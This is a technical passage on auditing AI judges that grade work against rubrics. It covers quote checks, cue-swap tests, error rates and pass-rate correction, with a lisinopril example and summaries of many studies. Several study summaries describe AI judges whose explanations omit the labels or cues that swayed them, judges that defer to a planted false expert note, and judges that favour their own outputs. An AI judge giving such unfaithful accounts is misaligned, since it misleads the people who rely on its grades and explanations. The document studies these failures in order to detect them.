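A second model can take over much of the reading. The simplest check gives it one criterion and one quote with its surrounding sentences, and asks whether the passage alone satisfies the criterion. The ban on outside knowledge applies to this model too. Some systems instead check whether the quoted statement is true. For example, karenina can compare extracted passages with web search results. This helps find false claims in the work, but it does not help with C5, where the quoted statement is true and the verdict is still wrong.

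Such checkers raise false alarms. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) tests systems that answer questions about Canadian case law from retrieved documents. An AI judge decides whether the documents support each claim in an answer. The researchers examined about 25 claims that the judge had marked unsupported. In 38% of them, the judge had penalized a sentence that only introduced or tied together the documents, such as a restatement of the question. In another case, the step that rewrites each claim to stand on its own had swapped the government for the employer, so the judge checked a claim the answer never made. A reviewer who accepted every alarm would have replaced some sound material with errors.

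Zhang and colleagues tested a different link in the record, the one between explanation and verdict. Their auditor was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model than the judges it checked. For each verdict it received the graded response, the criterion, the judge's explanation and the verdict, and answered whether the explanation logically supports the verdict. The instructions set a different standard for each kind of verdict:

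- An explanation supports "true" only if it covers every required part of the criterion.
- An explanation supports "false" if it identifies at least one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficient.
- An explanation that contradicts the verdict, or is too vague to justify it, counts as inconsistent.

The researchers compared protocols by the share of verdicts that the auditor called consistent with the judge's explanations. They did this in eight settings, combining two judges, two models under training and two subject areas, medicine and science. Yes-or-no verdicts were more consistent than ratings from 0 to 10 in seven of the eight, even though the auditor's instructions allowed small differences for ratings. Asking the judge for all criteria in one call greatly reduced consistency for the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and had mixed effects for GPT-OSS-20B. A team that uses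 a small judge and grades whole rubrics at once would therefore benefit most from this check.

High consistency does not show that the verdicts are correct. Judges that gave the verdict first were generally more consistent than judges that explained first, but they made more errors in the graded work's favor and fewer against it. The labels used to measure these errors came from a majority vote of three models, one of which was the auditor, so they are not an independent standard.

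The auditor compares the explanation with the verdict. It is given the response but isn't asked whether the explanation describes the response correctly. In the version for ratings, it is also told not to object merely because it would have graded the answer differently. The explanation for C2 is that the answer "directs the patient to professional advice before use". If that were true, "met" would be right, so the explanation and verdict are consistent, and the auditor misses the error. This check also doesn't test whether the stated reason produced the verdict.

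### When there is nothing to quote

The judge's verdict on C7 is a claim that something is missing. Confirming such a claim requires checking the whole work, though a single passage can refute it. Most claims of absence are "not met" verdicts, but some are "met" verdicts. If the rubric had phrased C7 as a fault, "fails to name a symptom that calls for emergency care", the judge would have made the same mistake by returning "met". A program that sorts verdicts for checking therefore has to go by what the criterion describes, not by the label alone.

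Rules that require a quote for everything handle these cases badly. In karenina, a result fails automatically if any quality scored with excerpts ends up without a valid one. That is sensible when the judge invents a quote, as it did for C2. But the judge correctly marked C8 "not met" because the answer asks the patient nothing. The rule would fail the result despite that correct verdict and push the judge to quote something irrelevant. Users can turn off excerpts for individual qualities, but the judge then gives only its reasoning, which leaves a reviewer with less to check.

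Word searches are an easy first check. Searching the lisinopril answer for "urgent", the word in the judge's explanation, finds nothing, but searching for "emergency" immediately finds the passage on numbness and trouble passing urine, which refutes C7. When a search finds a match, a glance at the passage can be enough to overturn a claim that something is missing. An empty result proves little, because the work may express the same idea in other words.

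For a more thorough search, the program can number the passages of the work and have a second model consider each one against the criterion. In place of a quote, the record can then store:

- the passages searched, and whether the judge's copy of the work was complete;
- any search terms, including synonyms;
- the nearest miss, which is the passage that comes closest to satisfying the criterion;
- a sentence explaining why the nearest miss falls short.

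For C8, the nearest miss might be the first sentence, which mentions lisinopril but does not ask what else the patient takes. A reviewer can confirm in seconds that it falls short and that the answer contains no questions. For C7, a judge that has to name the nearest miss would have good reason to reread the sentence about the emergency department. It might then correct its verdict, and if it did not, it would at least have pointed the reviewer to the passage that proves it wrong. Naming the nearest miss does not prove that the search was complete, since a judge that overlooked a passage once can overlook it again.

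The completeness of the searched text can matter more than the quality of the search. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) examined a method that looks up AI-generated legal citations in a national registry and treats a missing entry as a sign of invention. It tested the method on the same texts with two copies of the registry, one built in May 2026 and the other ten weeks later. The measured rate of invented citations fell from 15–21% to 0.1–1.1%, and the ranking of the four AI systems changed. Most of the apparent inventions were gaps in the earlier copy. The same can happen in grading if a long report loses its appendix during file conversion. Every "not met" verdict on the appendix would then be accurate for the judge's copy but wrong about the original report.

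A model can search all the documents and still wrongly report that something is missing. Some answers in *CanLegalRAGBench* wrongly stated that the documents lacked the requested information. In one, the model identified the burden of proof in its reasoning, then concluded that there was not enough evidence to determine it. Comparing the explanation with the verdict can catch this kind of contradiction, but not the error in C7, where the judge never mentions the passage.

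### Which evidence counts

Two careful readers can agree on which words a response contains and still reach opposite verdicts because they have different rules for what counts as evidence. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving judges the same responses under a strict rule, the usual prompt and a lenient rule, then measuring how often the verdict stayed the same. The strict rule accepts only what is directly observable in the response, while the lenient rule also accepts what the response as a whole reasonably supports. The answer fails C5 under the strict rule. Under the lenient rule, a judge could argue that advice to avoid ibuprofen with lisinopril implies some harm, though inferring harm to the kidneys specifically would still be a stretch.

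Rules on evidence can change which system ranks first. In *NEIGHBOR*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built an AI assistant that answers residents' questions about repairs, charges and local services in a large East Asian city. They compared seven systems on 50 questions. Three were plain language models, and four could also look up documents or records. A human expert and an AI judge each scored all 350 answers from 1 to 10 on the same six qualities with the same weights. Both saw the question, a reference answer and the system's answer, but not the documents or records the system had used.

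The expert's and the judge's instructions differed on details missing from the reference answer. The expert accepted reasonable additions that did not contradict it. The judge had to count a contact, address, clause or amount as fabricated if it was not in the reference answer or implied by the question. In one case, a resident asked about a regional fee regulation, and the reference answer left the rates to a separate pricing policy. Three of the systems stated the same rates per square meter. The expert gave each system 8 for avoiding fabrication, while the judge gave them 2 or 3 and recorded the rates as invented.

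The effect was largest for the systems that could look things up, since their answers contained more such details. The judge's average scores were within 0.42 points of the expert's for the plain models, but about 1 to 2 points lower for the other four systems. The two assessors ranked the seven systems very similarly, with a correlation of 0.93, but they disagreed about which was best. The expert scored the full system above the version with documents only, by 7.74 to 7.16, while the judge scored it below, by 5.80 to 6.04.

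Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difference in rules. The fee example fits that explanation well, but the difference in rules probably does not explain the whole gap. On answers from the systems with lookup, the judge's score for avoiding fabrication was 2.29 points below the expert's. That criterion has a weight of 0.25, so it contributes 0.57 points, less than half of the overall gap of 1.28. The judge also scored the same answers more than a point lower on empathy, where a rule about unlisted amounts should hardly matter. Rerunning the judge under the expert's rule would show how much of the difference the rule explains.

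Either rule can produce a wrong verdict. The expert's rule would pass an invented phone number that contradicts nothing in the reference answer, while the judge's would penalize a correct number that the system had looked up. Neither assessor could tell an invented number from a correct one without the underlying passages. Yang and colleagues suggest giving the judge those passages or adding a clear rule on such details to its rubric. Supplying the passages is better where possible, because the judge can then check a detail instead of presuming it true or false.

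The evidence rule in the grading record should state which texts count as evidence, whether the judge may draw inferences or use outside knowledge, and how to treat details that the reference answer lacks. The auditor then checks the verdict under the rule the judge received. If the rule is bad, the auditor should report a fault in the rubric rather than one wrong verdict, because changing the rule affects every verdict made under it.

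### C2, C5 and C7 under each check

The checks give different results for the three faulty verdicts on the lisinopril answer. The table shows these results under the strict rule, which allows no inference or outside knowledge.

| Check | C2: invented quote | C5: irrelevant quote | C7: overlooked passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the quote to the work | Caught | Rejected at 0.80 as first written, but passes once trimmed | Cannot run, as there is no quote |
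| Compare the quote with the criterion | Missed, because the invented sentence would satisfy C2 | Caught | Cannot run, as there is no quote |
| Compare the explanation with the verdict | Missed | Probably caught, because the explanation does not mention the kidneys | Missed |
| Search the whole work | Caught, as nothing mentions a pharmacist or doctor | Caught, as nothing mentions the kidneys | Caught, in the sentence on numbness and trouble passing urine |

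The explanation check catches C5 only because the judge described the quote loosely, as a warning of "a harmful interaction". If the judge had falsely written that the answer warns of kidney damage, the explanation would have supported the verdict and the auditor would have passed it.

Searching the whole work exposes all three errors, and for a six-sentence answer it makes the other checks nearly unnecessary. But for a forty-page report, a full search on every criterion amounts to grading the report again, with a new chance of overlooking something each time. The other checks take less effort and reduce the number of searches. In this record, the program checks the six quotes behind the "met" verdicts against the work and rejects the one for C2. A second model or a reviewer then compares the remaining five with their criteria and rejects the one for C5.

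The "met" verdicts on C2 and C5 may still be right despite the rejected evidence, because another sentence in the answer may satisfy the criterion. They therefore need the same search as the two "not met" verdicts, which makes four searches instead of eight. The searches find no passage that satisfies C2, C5 or C8 and one that satisfies C7, which brings the total to the correct five out of eight. However, nobody has searched for passages that contradict the four remaining "met" verdicts. Those verdicts need a full search too where such a contradiction could hurt someone, as with advice on doses.

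## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

Comparing a grading record with the graded work can show that a quote is genuine and supports a "met" verdict, but not that the judge returned "met" because of that quote. An explanation is faithful only if it states what determined the verdict, and a judge can write a convincing explanation that leaves this out.

The lisinopril answer does include the point that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure, so "met" is the right verdict on C1 and the judge's justification is accurate. But suppose the prompt had presented the answer as a doctor's work, and the judge would have marked C1 "met" for any answer presented that way. The explanation would then be unfaithful even though it quoted the right sentence, because the attribution to a doctor determined the verdict. On C5, the words about lisinopril working less well may have persuaded the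 judge. If so, its explanation is faithful even though the verdict is wrong.

An auditor needs only checkable evidence to decide whether one verdict is right. What actually caused the verdict matters to someone who wants to predict how the judge will treat other work or check whether it favors some authors over others. A company that plans to train a model on the judge's verdicts needs to know the cause for the same reasons.

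Asking a second model to read the explanation is a poor way to find out whether the stated reasons produced the verdict. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three AI judges rated explanations that 20 language models had written for denied requests. When asked whether the reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. Those ratings barely distinguished faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, scoring 0.54 to 0.56 on a measure where 0.5 is chance.

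### Swapping a cue

A more direct method is to run an experiment on the judge:

1. Choose a cue that the rubric gives no weight but that the judge could meet in practice, such as the author's name, the date or an earlier reviewer's note.
2. Grade the work with the cue and again with its opposite. Keep the work, rubric, judge and the rest of the prompt identical.
3. Send one of the prompts a second time, unchanged, to see how many verdicts change by chance.
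4. Compare the verdicts. If swapping the cue changes more of them than repetition does, the cue influences the judge.
5. Read the explanations for the changed verdicts. If they discuss only the work, they omit something that made a difference.

If the verdict stays the same when a cue is changed, that shows only that the cue did not matter in that case. Different wording in the explanation is also weak evidence that the reason changed, because the same reason can be worded in many ways.

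### Labels on near-identical summaries

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, ran cue tests on a dataset of 1,000 summaries. In most of their experiments, one language model wrote two paraphrases with the same content, and a judge picked the better one or declared a tie. Two people who compared 100 pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to a traditional program that extracts sentences. There were five conditions:

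| Condition | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| Blind | No labels |
| Truth | The true labels (true only in name for the paraphrases, since one model wrote both) |
| Flip | The same labels, inverted |
| Placebo | A credible-looking badge that carries no information |
| Reveal-after | Inverted labels, then the true ones once the judge has decided |

The researchers measured how often the judge recognized a tie, how evenly it split its other choices, how much labels shifted those choices, and how often it reversed itself after the correction. When the verdict stayed the same, they also measured how much the explanation changed and whether its language leaned toward the label.

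The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for a direct verdict without labels, they never declared a tie and chose summary 1 in 46% to 55% of cases. When labels credited summary 1 to a language model, they chose it in 75% to 100% of cases. With the uninformative badge, four judges favored summary 1, in 68% to 100% of cases, and the fifth favored summary 2 in 77%. When the researchers corrected the inverted labels, the judges giving direct verdicts reversed 76% to 85% of them.

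The results with inverted labels are harder to interpret. If the judges had followed the labels, inverting them should have moved the preference to summary 2, yet summary 1 still won 75% to 100% of the time. The paper describes this as resistance to misleading labels in its main text, but as anchoring on them in its appendix. The judges' choices clearly changed when labels were added, but it is uncertain whether the labels' content was the reason. When the two texts were identical, the judges declared ties in about 98% of cases despite the labels. Labels may therefore affect the verdict only when the texts differ at least slightly, which gives the judge something to base a reason on.

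The evidence on the explanations is weaker. When the verdict stayed the same, the explanation's language favored the label in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B and 25% to 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but in 10% or fewer for the other three models. Tapwal and colleagues also report an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between explanations with and without labels. Under their formula, a distance of 0.5 already means the texts are unrelated, so these values are hard to believe for two explanations of the same choice. They give no confidence intervals for any of their results.

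### When reasoning by criteria makes things worse

The same judges also worked through four criteria (accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency) before deciding. Without labels, this helped a great deal, and they recognized 71% to 84% of pairs as ties. With the true labels, ties fell to between 8% and 22%, and the share of choices for summary 1 rose by 55 to 71 points, compared with 29 to 49 points for direct verdicts. Part of that gap arises because the judges already chose summary 1 about half the time in direct verdicts without labels, so that share could not rise by much more than 50 points.

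Changes of style provide better evidence. The researchers padded one summary with redundant text, or made its tone more confident, without altering the facts. Judges that reasoned by criteria moved 8 to 14 points toward the altered summary, while direct judges moved 4 to 11. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency let a judge reward an assertive tone. A rubric can therefore amplify rationalization, because each criterion gives the judge another way to justify a preference it already has. Narrow criteria should leave less room for this than "fluency" does. For example, a confident tone probably wouldn't help a summary meet a criterion that requires a warning about the kidneys, though the study did not test criteria of that kind.

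Their remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, fixes the evidence before the judge may state a preference:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, with quotes, and gives no score or verdict.
2. The notes are then locked against editing.
3. The judge scores each criterion from 0 to 5, using only the locked notes.
4. The scores are added up to give the ranking, and a short justification has to refer to the notes.

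With this protocol, the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of cases under the blind, true, inverted and placebo conditions, and split the rest almost evenly. They reversed only 5% to 22% of verdicts after the correction. These are large improvements, but a judge that always declared a tie would have done even better on this test. The paper doesn't report separate Proof-Before-Preference results for its comparison of clearly unequal summaries, so it is unclear how well judges using the protocol recognize real differences in quality.

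In rubric grading, the judge could quote the passage that meets each criterion, or the one that comes closest, and lock these notes before giving any verdict. But if the notes omit the passage on numbness, a judge restricted to them has to mark C7 "not met", so a reviewer still has to search the work for missed passages.

The step that produces the verdict should also not see the cue. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files to check another AI system's work. The researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, then failed the work in deference to the expert.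 A model that compared the runs found the same pattern in 67% to 75% of such reversals by the two Claude judges: they checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then deferred.

A grading program can prevent this failure by removing author labels and reviewers' notes before it calls the judge, but it cannot remove cues that are part of the work, such as tone or length.

### How seldom judges mention the cue

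*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether judges' explanations mention the cue. Six judges chose between two answers to a factual question or two short pieces of creative writing, with 100 pairs of each kind. The cue was a sentence after each text that gave invented information about its source, its date, or its author's age, gender, ethnicity or education. The researchers swapped the cues between the two texts and counted how often the judges' explanations mentioned them.

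The table gives the results on creative writing for two of the judges. The shift is the percentage-point difference in how often the judge chose the first text when it carried one label rather than the other.

| Cue (a positive shift favors the first label) | GPT-4o: shift | GPT-4o: mentions cue | Claude 3 Haiku: shift | Claude 3 Haiku: mentions cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025 / 1950 | 16 | 0% | 71 | 0% |
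| Human / language model | 16 | 0% | 25 | 0% |
| Educated / uneducated author | 8 | 1.5% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Old / young author | 8 | 0% | 29 | 0% |
| Male / female author | −2 | 0% | −6 | 0% |
| Black / White author | 0 | 0% | 4 | 0% |

Across all cues and judges, the average shift was about 23 points on creative writing and 18 on factual answers. Explanations mentioned the cue in about 2% of cases on creative writing and 10% on factual answers. Gender and ethnicity had little consistent effect. With 100 pairs per condition, the smaller shifts in the table could be due to chance. The measure can also understate a cue's influence, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

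Preferring the newer of two factual answers isn't necessarily irrational, since the older one may be out of date. The prompt also asked for only a brief reason, which left little room to list every influence. Even so, Claude 3 Haiku's explanations of its choices between stories would have given an auditor no sign that the date moved those choices by 71 points.

Mentioning a cue does not show that it had an effect either. On factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although swapping the labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may repeat a hint only to reject it, and argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Auditors should therefore check whether the explanation acknowledges the cue's influence. If a model does this checking, a person should review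 a sample of its decisions. When that paper used a small model to detect such acknowledgments, only 36% of the cases it flagged were real.

### Tests on single criteria

The two label studies compare whole texts, but a judge using a rubric assesses one criterion at a time. The closest test of labels on single criteria is a second experiment by Brown and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked each item on a list of possible errors as present or absent. Telling the judge in a note that an error was present had far more effect than asking it to check for the error. The effect was larger when the note was attributed to a "domain expert" than to an earlier AI judge, and larger with "definitely" than with "might". A note that named a source but made no claim had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

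A judge can also pass a cue test by ignoring the work it is judging. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested changes that should alter the verdict. For criteria from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with clinician-written rubrics, a model wrote one answer meant to satisfy the criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. When the researchers kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another.

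These figures probably overstate the problem for stronger judges. The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, and another small model wrote the altered answers and criteria. Some of these may not have been true opposites, despite a manual check. The design is still useful because it detects a judge whose explanations refer to the text but whose verdicts hardly depend on it.

Some influences on the verdict are unlabeled, such as a judge's preference for its own outputs. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can verify to measure how often judges marked a failed criterion "met". They divided each judge's rate on its own outputs by its rate on unrelated models' outputs. On coding problems, the ratio for GPT-5 was about 20, though its verdicts were 97% accurate overall. The ratio fell when the researchers compared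 outputs of similar difficulty, but stayed well above 1 in most groups. On an instruction-following test, the ratio was 1.47, but its interval included 1, which would mean no bias.

Judges showed slightly more self-preference when they graded one criterion at a time than when they graded all of them at once. Pombal and colleagues suggest that the narrow focus may make failures easier to rationalize. Their judges returned only a verdict, so the study shows a bias but not how an explanation would have hidden it. On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for some topics, including emergency referrals, the subject of C7.

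The rubric can also act as a cue. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a verdict on one criterion can change with the other criteria in the same call. Chen and colleagues report that the order of the criteria and the labels on score levels can also affect verdicts, and note that replacing the judge does not remove biases built into the prompt. It is therefore worth shuffling the criteria in a cue test.

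### Newer models and longer reasoning

Judges have become less sensitive to some cues. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared judges from 2024 with newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The newer language-model judges hardly changed their verdicts when two answers swapped places. The study also tested typed decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted verdict, and found them more biased. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. Because these models don't explain their verdicts, an auditor can only test their behavior.

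More reasoning does not reliably help. Pombal and colleagues found that greater reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on the instruction-following test. Among the Claude judges that Brown and colleagues studied, longer investigations were associated with more reversals, though harder cases may explain both. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), longer deliberation did not reduce the influence of an irrelevant number in the prompt. Telling models to restate every number first helped slightly, but the test had only five items and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

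Results on whether reasoning models acknowledge cues also depend on the test. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that faithfulness varied with where and how the cue appeared, so a good result for one cue is weak evidence about another. One of the two AI judges that scored the reasoning also gave higher faithfulness rates than the other for every model.

### If the evidence holds up, does the cause matter?

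A defender of itemized verdicts can reply that a verdict may be right and checkable whatever produced it. This holds for C1, because anyone can read the sentence about blood pressure, and a hidden preference for doctors would not make "met" wrong. The judge's inner workings also don't matter to a student appealing a verdict, who needs to know whether the essay meets the criterion. Many criterion-level verdicts can be defended this way.

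The reply fails when the evidence allows either verdict. Suppose a rubric asks whether an essay "develops its argument", and 100 essays are borderline. A judge could mark "met" for the 50 labeled as written by native speakers and "not met" for the other 50, with a genuine quote and a reasonable explanation each time. A reviewer who checked the verdicts one by one might accept all 100 and miss the discrimination. Lukassen and colleagues found that cues mostly changed verdicts that the typed decision models were unsure of, so close calls are a good place to look for this effect.

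A judge and a clinician can find different things missing from the same medical answer, as in the comparison by DeLucia and colleagues. A developer who acts on the judge's reason could then add the wrong information and leave the dangerous omission in place.

Evidence that supports a judge's past verdicts is a weak guide to its verdicts on new kinds of work if the judge relied on something other than its stated reasons. A judge that rewards confidence may look accurate as long as the confident answers are also good. A model trained on that judge's verdicts can then learn to sound confident without giving good answers. Rules that summarize a judge's behavior might help people anticipate this, but in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025), such rules improved users' understanding only marginally.

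### A test an auditor can run

The following test is designed to detect a shift of 5 percentage points in the share of "met" verdicts when the same answers are labeled "written by a doctor" and "written by an AI chatbot". Each pair is one answer graded on one criterion under both labels. The number of pairs needed depends on how many verdicts change in either direction, because changes that cancel out make a net shift harder to detect. The figures below come from the standard formula for paired yes-or-no results, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point shift.

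| Share of verdicts that change | Paired gradings needed |
|---|---|
| 5% (all in one direction) | 155 |
| 10% | 312 |
| 20% | 626 |

If a small pilot suggests that about 10% of verdicts will change, the auditor draws 312 answers and grades one criterion in each. Grading all eight criteria in 39 answers would be easier, but verdicts on the same answer tend to be wrong together, so the test would need more than 312 pairs.

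The program grades each answer under both labels and repeats one of the two prompts unchanged, for a total of 936 verdicts. Let *a* be the number of pairs with "met" only under the doctor label, and *b* the number with "met" only under the chatbot label. Then:

shift = (*a* − *b*) ÷ number of pairs

test statistic = (*a* − *b*)² ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Suppose *a* is 23 and *b* is 8. The shift is 15 ÷ 312, or 4.8 points, and the statistic is 225 ÷ 31, or 7.3. This exceeds 3.84, the cutoff for significance at the 5% level, so the label probably influences the judge. If *a* and *b* were instead 15 and 16, the 95% interval would run from about −3.5 to 3.5 points, which would make a 5-point shift unlikely. The repeated prompts show how many of the 31 changes to expect by chance. Lukassen and colleagues subtract this number before they call a judge biased.

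The auditor then reads both explanations for each of the 31 changed verdicts and notes whether either acknowledges the label. As a control, the auditor takes about 30 answers that the judge correctly marked "met", deletes every passage that satisfies the criterion and has the judge grade them again. If many verdicts stay at "met", the judge often misses the removal of relevant text, so an unchanged verdict in the label test is only weak evidence that the label had no effect.

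## Measuring how often the verdicts are wrong

Swapping cues can reveal what influences a judge, but not how many of its verdicts are wrong. To measure that, an auditor needs correct verdicts for comparison, and for most rubrics only people can supply them. People who haven't seen the judge's verdicts give their own on a sample of the same criteria, and the auditor counts how many differ from the judge's.

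### Where the correct verdicts come from

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) took unusual care over the labeling in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They collected research reports and coding sessions produced by AI agents and paired them with criteria to make 2,458 yes-or-no questions. A hired team and an internal group answered every question without seeing each other's labels or any AI judge's verdicts. The researchers then settled each disagreement by going back to the evidence. The labeling took about 500 hours, or roughly 12 minutes per question.

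The two groups agreed on 90.4% of the questions, so a judge that disagrees with one person on a tenth of its verdicts may be no worse than a second person.

Human labels can also be wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares AI judges with human raters on nine collections of graded work. One of the graded answers falsely states that an SD card doesn't need a power supply. Two of the three raters called it entirely accurate. The AI judges marked it only partially accurate, and the three that write explanations pointed to the false statement. The comparison still counts the AI judges' verdicts as errors because it treats the raters' label as correct.

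An auditor should have someone reread the cases where the judge and the label differ, mixed with some where they agree, without telling that person which verdict came from the judge. Rereading only the disagreements favors the judge, because labels can then change only toward its verdicts, and mistakes that the judge and the raters share go unnoticed.

### Two error rates instead of one accuracy figure

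One of the nine collections contains chatbot replies to health questions from HealthBench. Two to five physicians judged whether a reply met each criterion, and the majority decision became the label. The table compares 406 of these labels with the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-priced OpenAI model.

| | Luna: met | Luna: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: met | 130 | 88 | 218 |
| Physicians: not met | 32 | 156 | 188 |

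Luna agreed with the physicians on 286 of the 406 criteria, an accuracy of 70.4%. It gave a false "met" on 32 of the 188 criteria that the replies failed (17.0%) and a false "not met" on 88 of the 218 that they satisfied (40.4%). The accuracy figure alone doesn't show this difference, which matters to anyone using the grades. A chatbot's developer, for example, would have good reason to contest Luna's "not met" verdicts.

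Some agreement arises by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ), the unweighted form of the measure that Hong and colleagues used, corrects for this by asking how often two graders would agree if each kept its own share of "met" verdicts but handed them out at random:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Luna marked 39.9% of the criteria "met" and the physicians 53.7%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.399 × 0.537 + 0.601 × 0.463, or 0.493, and κ is (0.704 − 0.493) ÷ (1 − 0.493), or 0.42.

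The next table adds two other low-priced language models and Jev, a typed decision model, which returns only probabilities.

| Judge | Accuracy | κ | False "met" rate | False "not met" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | 0.59 | 22.3% | 18.8% |
| Jev | 77.1% | 0.54 | 31.4% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4% | 0.53 | 23.9% | 23.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | 0.42 | 17.0% | 40.4% |

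Luna has the lowest accuracy but also the lowest rate of false "met" verdicts. Someone who mainly worries about a judge crediting a response for a safety warning it doesn't contain might prefer Luna to Gemini.

Accuracy is most misleading when nearly all criteria have the same correct verdict. In the coding sessions that Peng and colleagues used, the agents had satisfied 698 of 843 criteria. A judge that always returned "met" would be right on 82.8% of them and miss all 145 failures. A judge that recognized 97% of satisfied criteria and 60% of failed ones would be about 91% accurate on this set, but it would still mark 58 of the 145 failures as met.

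Peng and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that a judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. The judge that marks every criterion as met scores 50%, the same as guessing, and the second judge scores 78.5%. Balanced accuracy still combines the two kinds of error into one number, so an auditor should report both error rates next to it.

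An audit also needs both rates for each criterion. One criterion in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* asks whether a reply in a conversation is understandable. Raters said that 23 of 72 replies were not, and no judge identified more than 8 of the 23. The judges may not be at fault, because graders are supposed to ignore whether a reply is well formed under this criterion, yet the raters failed replies that contradicted themselves. A high error rate on one criterion is a reason to read that criterion before replacing the judge.

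An audit should count failed calls separately. DeepSeek's model returned nothing on two of the health criteria, and the grading software recorded "not met" both times, so the failures look like real verdicts. None of the language models answered "cannot assess" on the health criteria, so a judge may not use that verdict even when it is offered.

### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's error rates can change how good a whole system appears. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three judges grade the same responses from one small model. When the judges read all the criteria at once and gave no reasoning, GPT-5.1 scored the responses at 55% and GPT-4o at 80%. When they graded each criterion in a separate call and gave reasoning, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%, which is still wide enough to change a decision.

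If an auditor knows how often a judge recognizes true passes and true failures, simple algebra gives an estimate of the real pass rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let *p* be the true pass rate, *s* the share of true passes that the judge passes and *t* the share of true failures that it fails. The judge passes some good items and some bad ones:

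reported pass rate = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (reported pass rate + *t* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *t* − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of items, and it recognizes 97% of true passes and 60% of true failures. Then *p* is (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ (0.97 + 0.60 − 1), which is 0.40 ÷ 0.57, or about 70%. Of 1,000 items, about 702 should pass, and the judge passes 681 of them. It also passes 119 of the 298 that should fail, for a total of 800, which matches the 80% pass rate.

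The result depends heavily on *t*, which is usually the harder share to estimate because failures are rarer. If the judge flagged only 50% of true failures, the corrected rate would be 64%, and if it flagged 70%, the rate would be 75%.

The two shares also have to come from the same kind of work as the verdicts being corrected. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Luna also graded chemistry exam answers. It marked 61.7% of the criteria "met", close to the teaching assistants' 59.5%. Correcting Luna's figure with its error rates on health replies gives (0.617 + 0.830 − 1) ÷ (0.596 + 0.830 − 1), an estimated true pass rate of 105%. An auditor can tell that this result is wrong because it is above 100%, but if the error rates had been slightly closer to the right ones, the result would still have been wrong and would have looked plausible.

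Pombal and colleagues found that a judge can be more lenient toward its own outputs, so a comparison between two systems may need separate error rates for each. The correction adjusts only the rate and leaves every wrong verdict in the records, so a developer who learns that the true pass rate is 70% still doesn't know which of the passed items should have failed.

### What current judges achieve

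Peng and colleagues tested 18 models, giving each judge one criterion at a time. On research reports, which averaged about 7,100 tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest balanced accuracy, 94.7%. On coding sessions, which averaged 49,400 tokens, GPT-5.4 had the highest, 89.4%. The two human groups averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. That comparison somewhat favors the humans, because their answers went into those labels, so the best judges were probably about as accurate as trained annotators. Weak judges were much less accurate. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.6% on the reports, barely better than guessing.

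The researchers read the stronger models' errors and found two main patterns. Some judges treated partial evidence as satisfying the whole criterion, which produces a false "met". Others added requirements that the criterion didn't contain, which produces a false "not met". The same model could make both kinds of error. GPT-5.4, for example, was strict on coding sessions and more permissive on research reports.

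The wording of the prompt also changed the results. On a sample of the coding sessions, telling judges to accept only explicit and complete evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An error rate therefore applies only to one combination of judge, prompt and type of work, and a published figure can't replace a team's own measurement.

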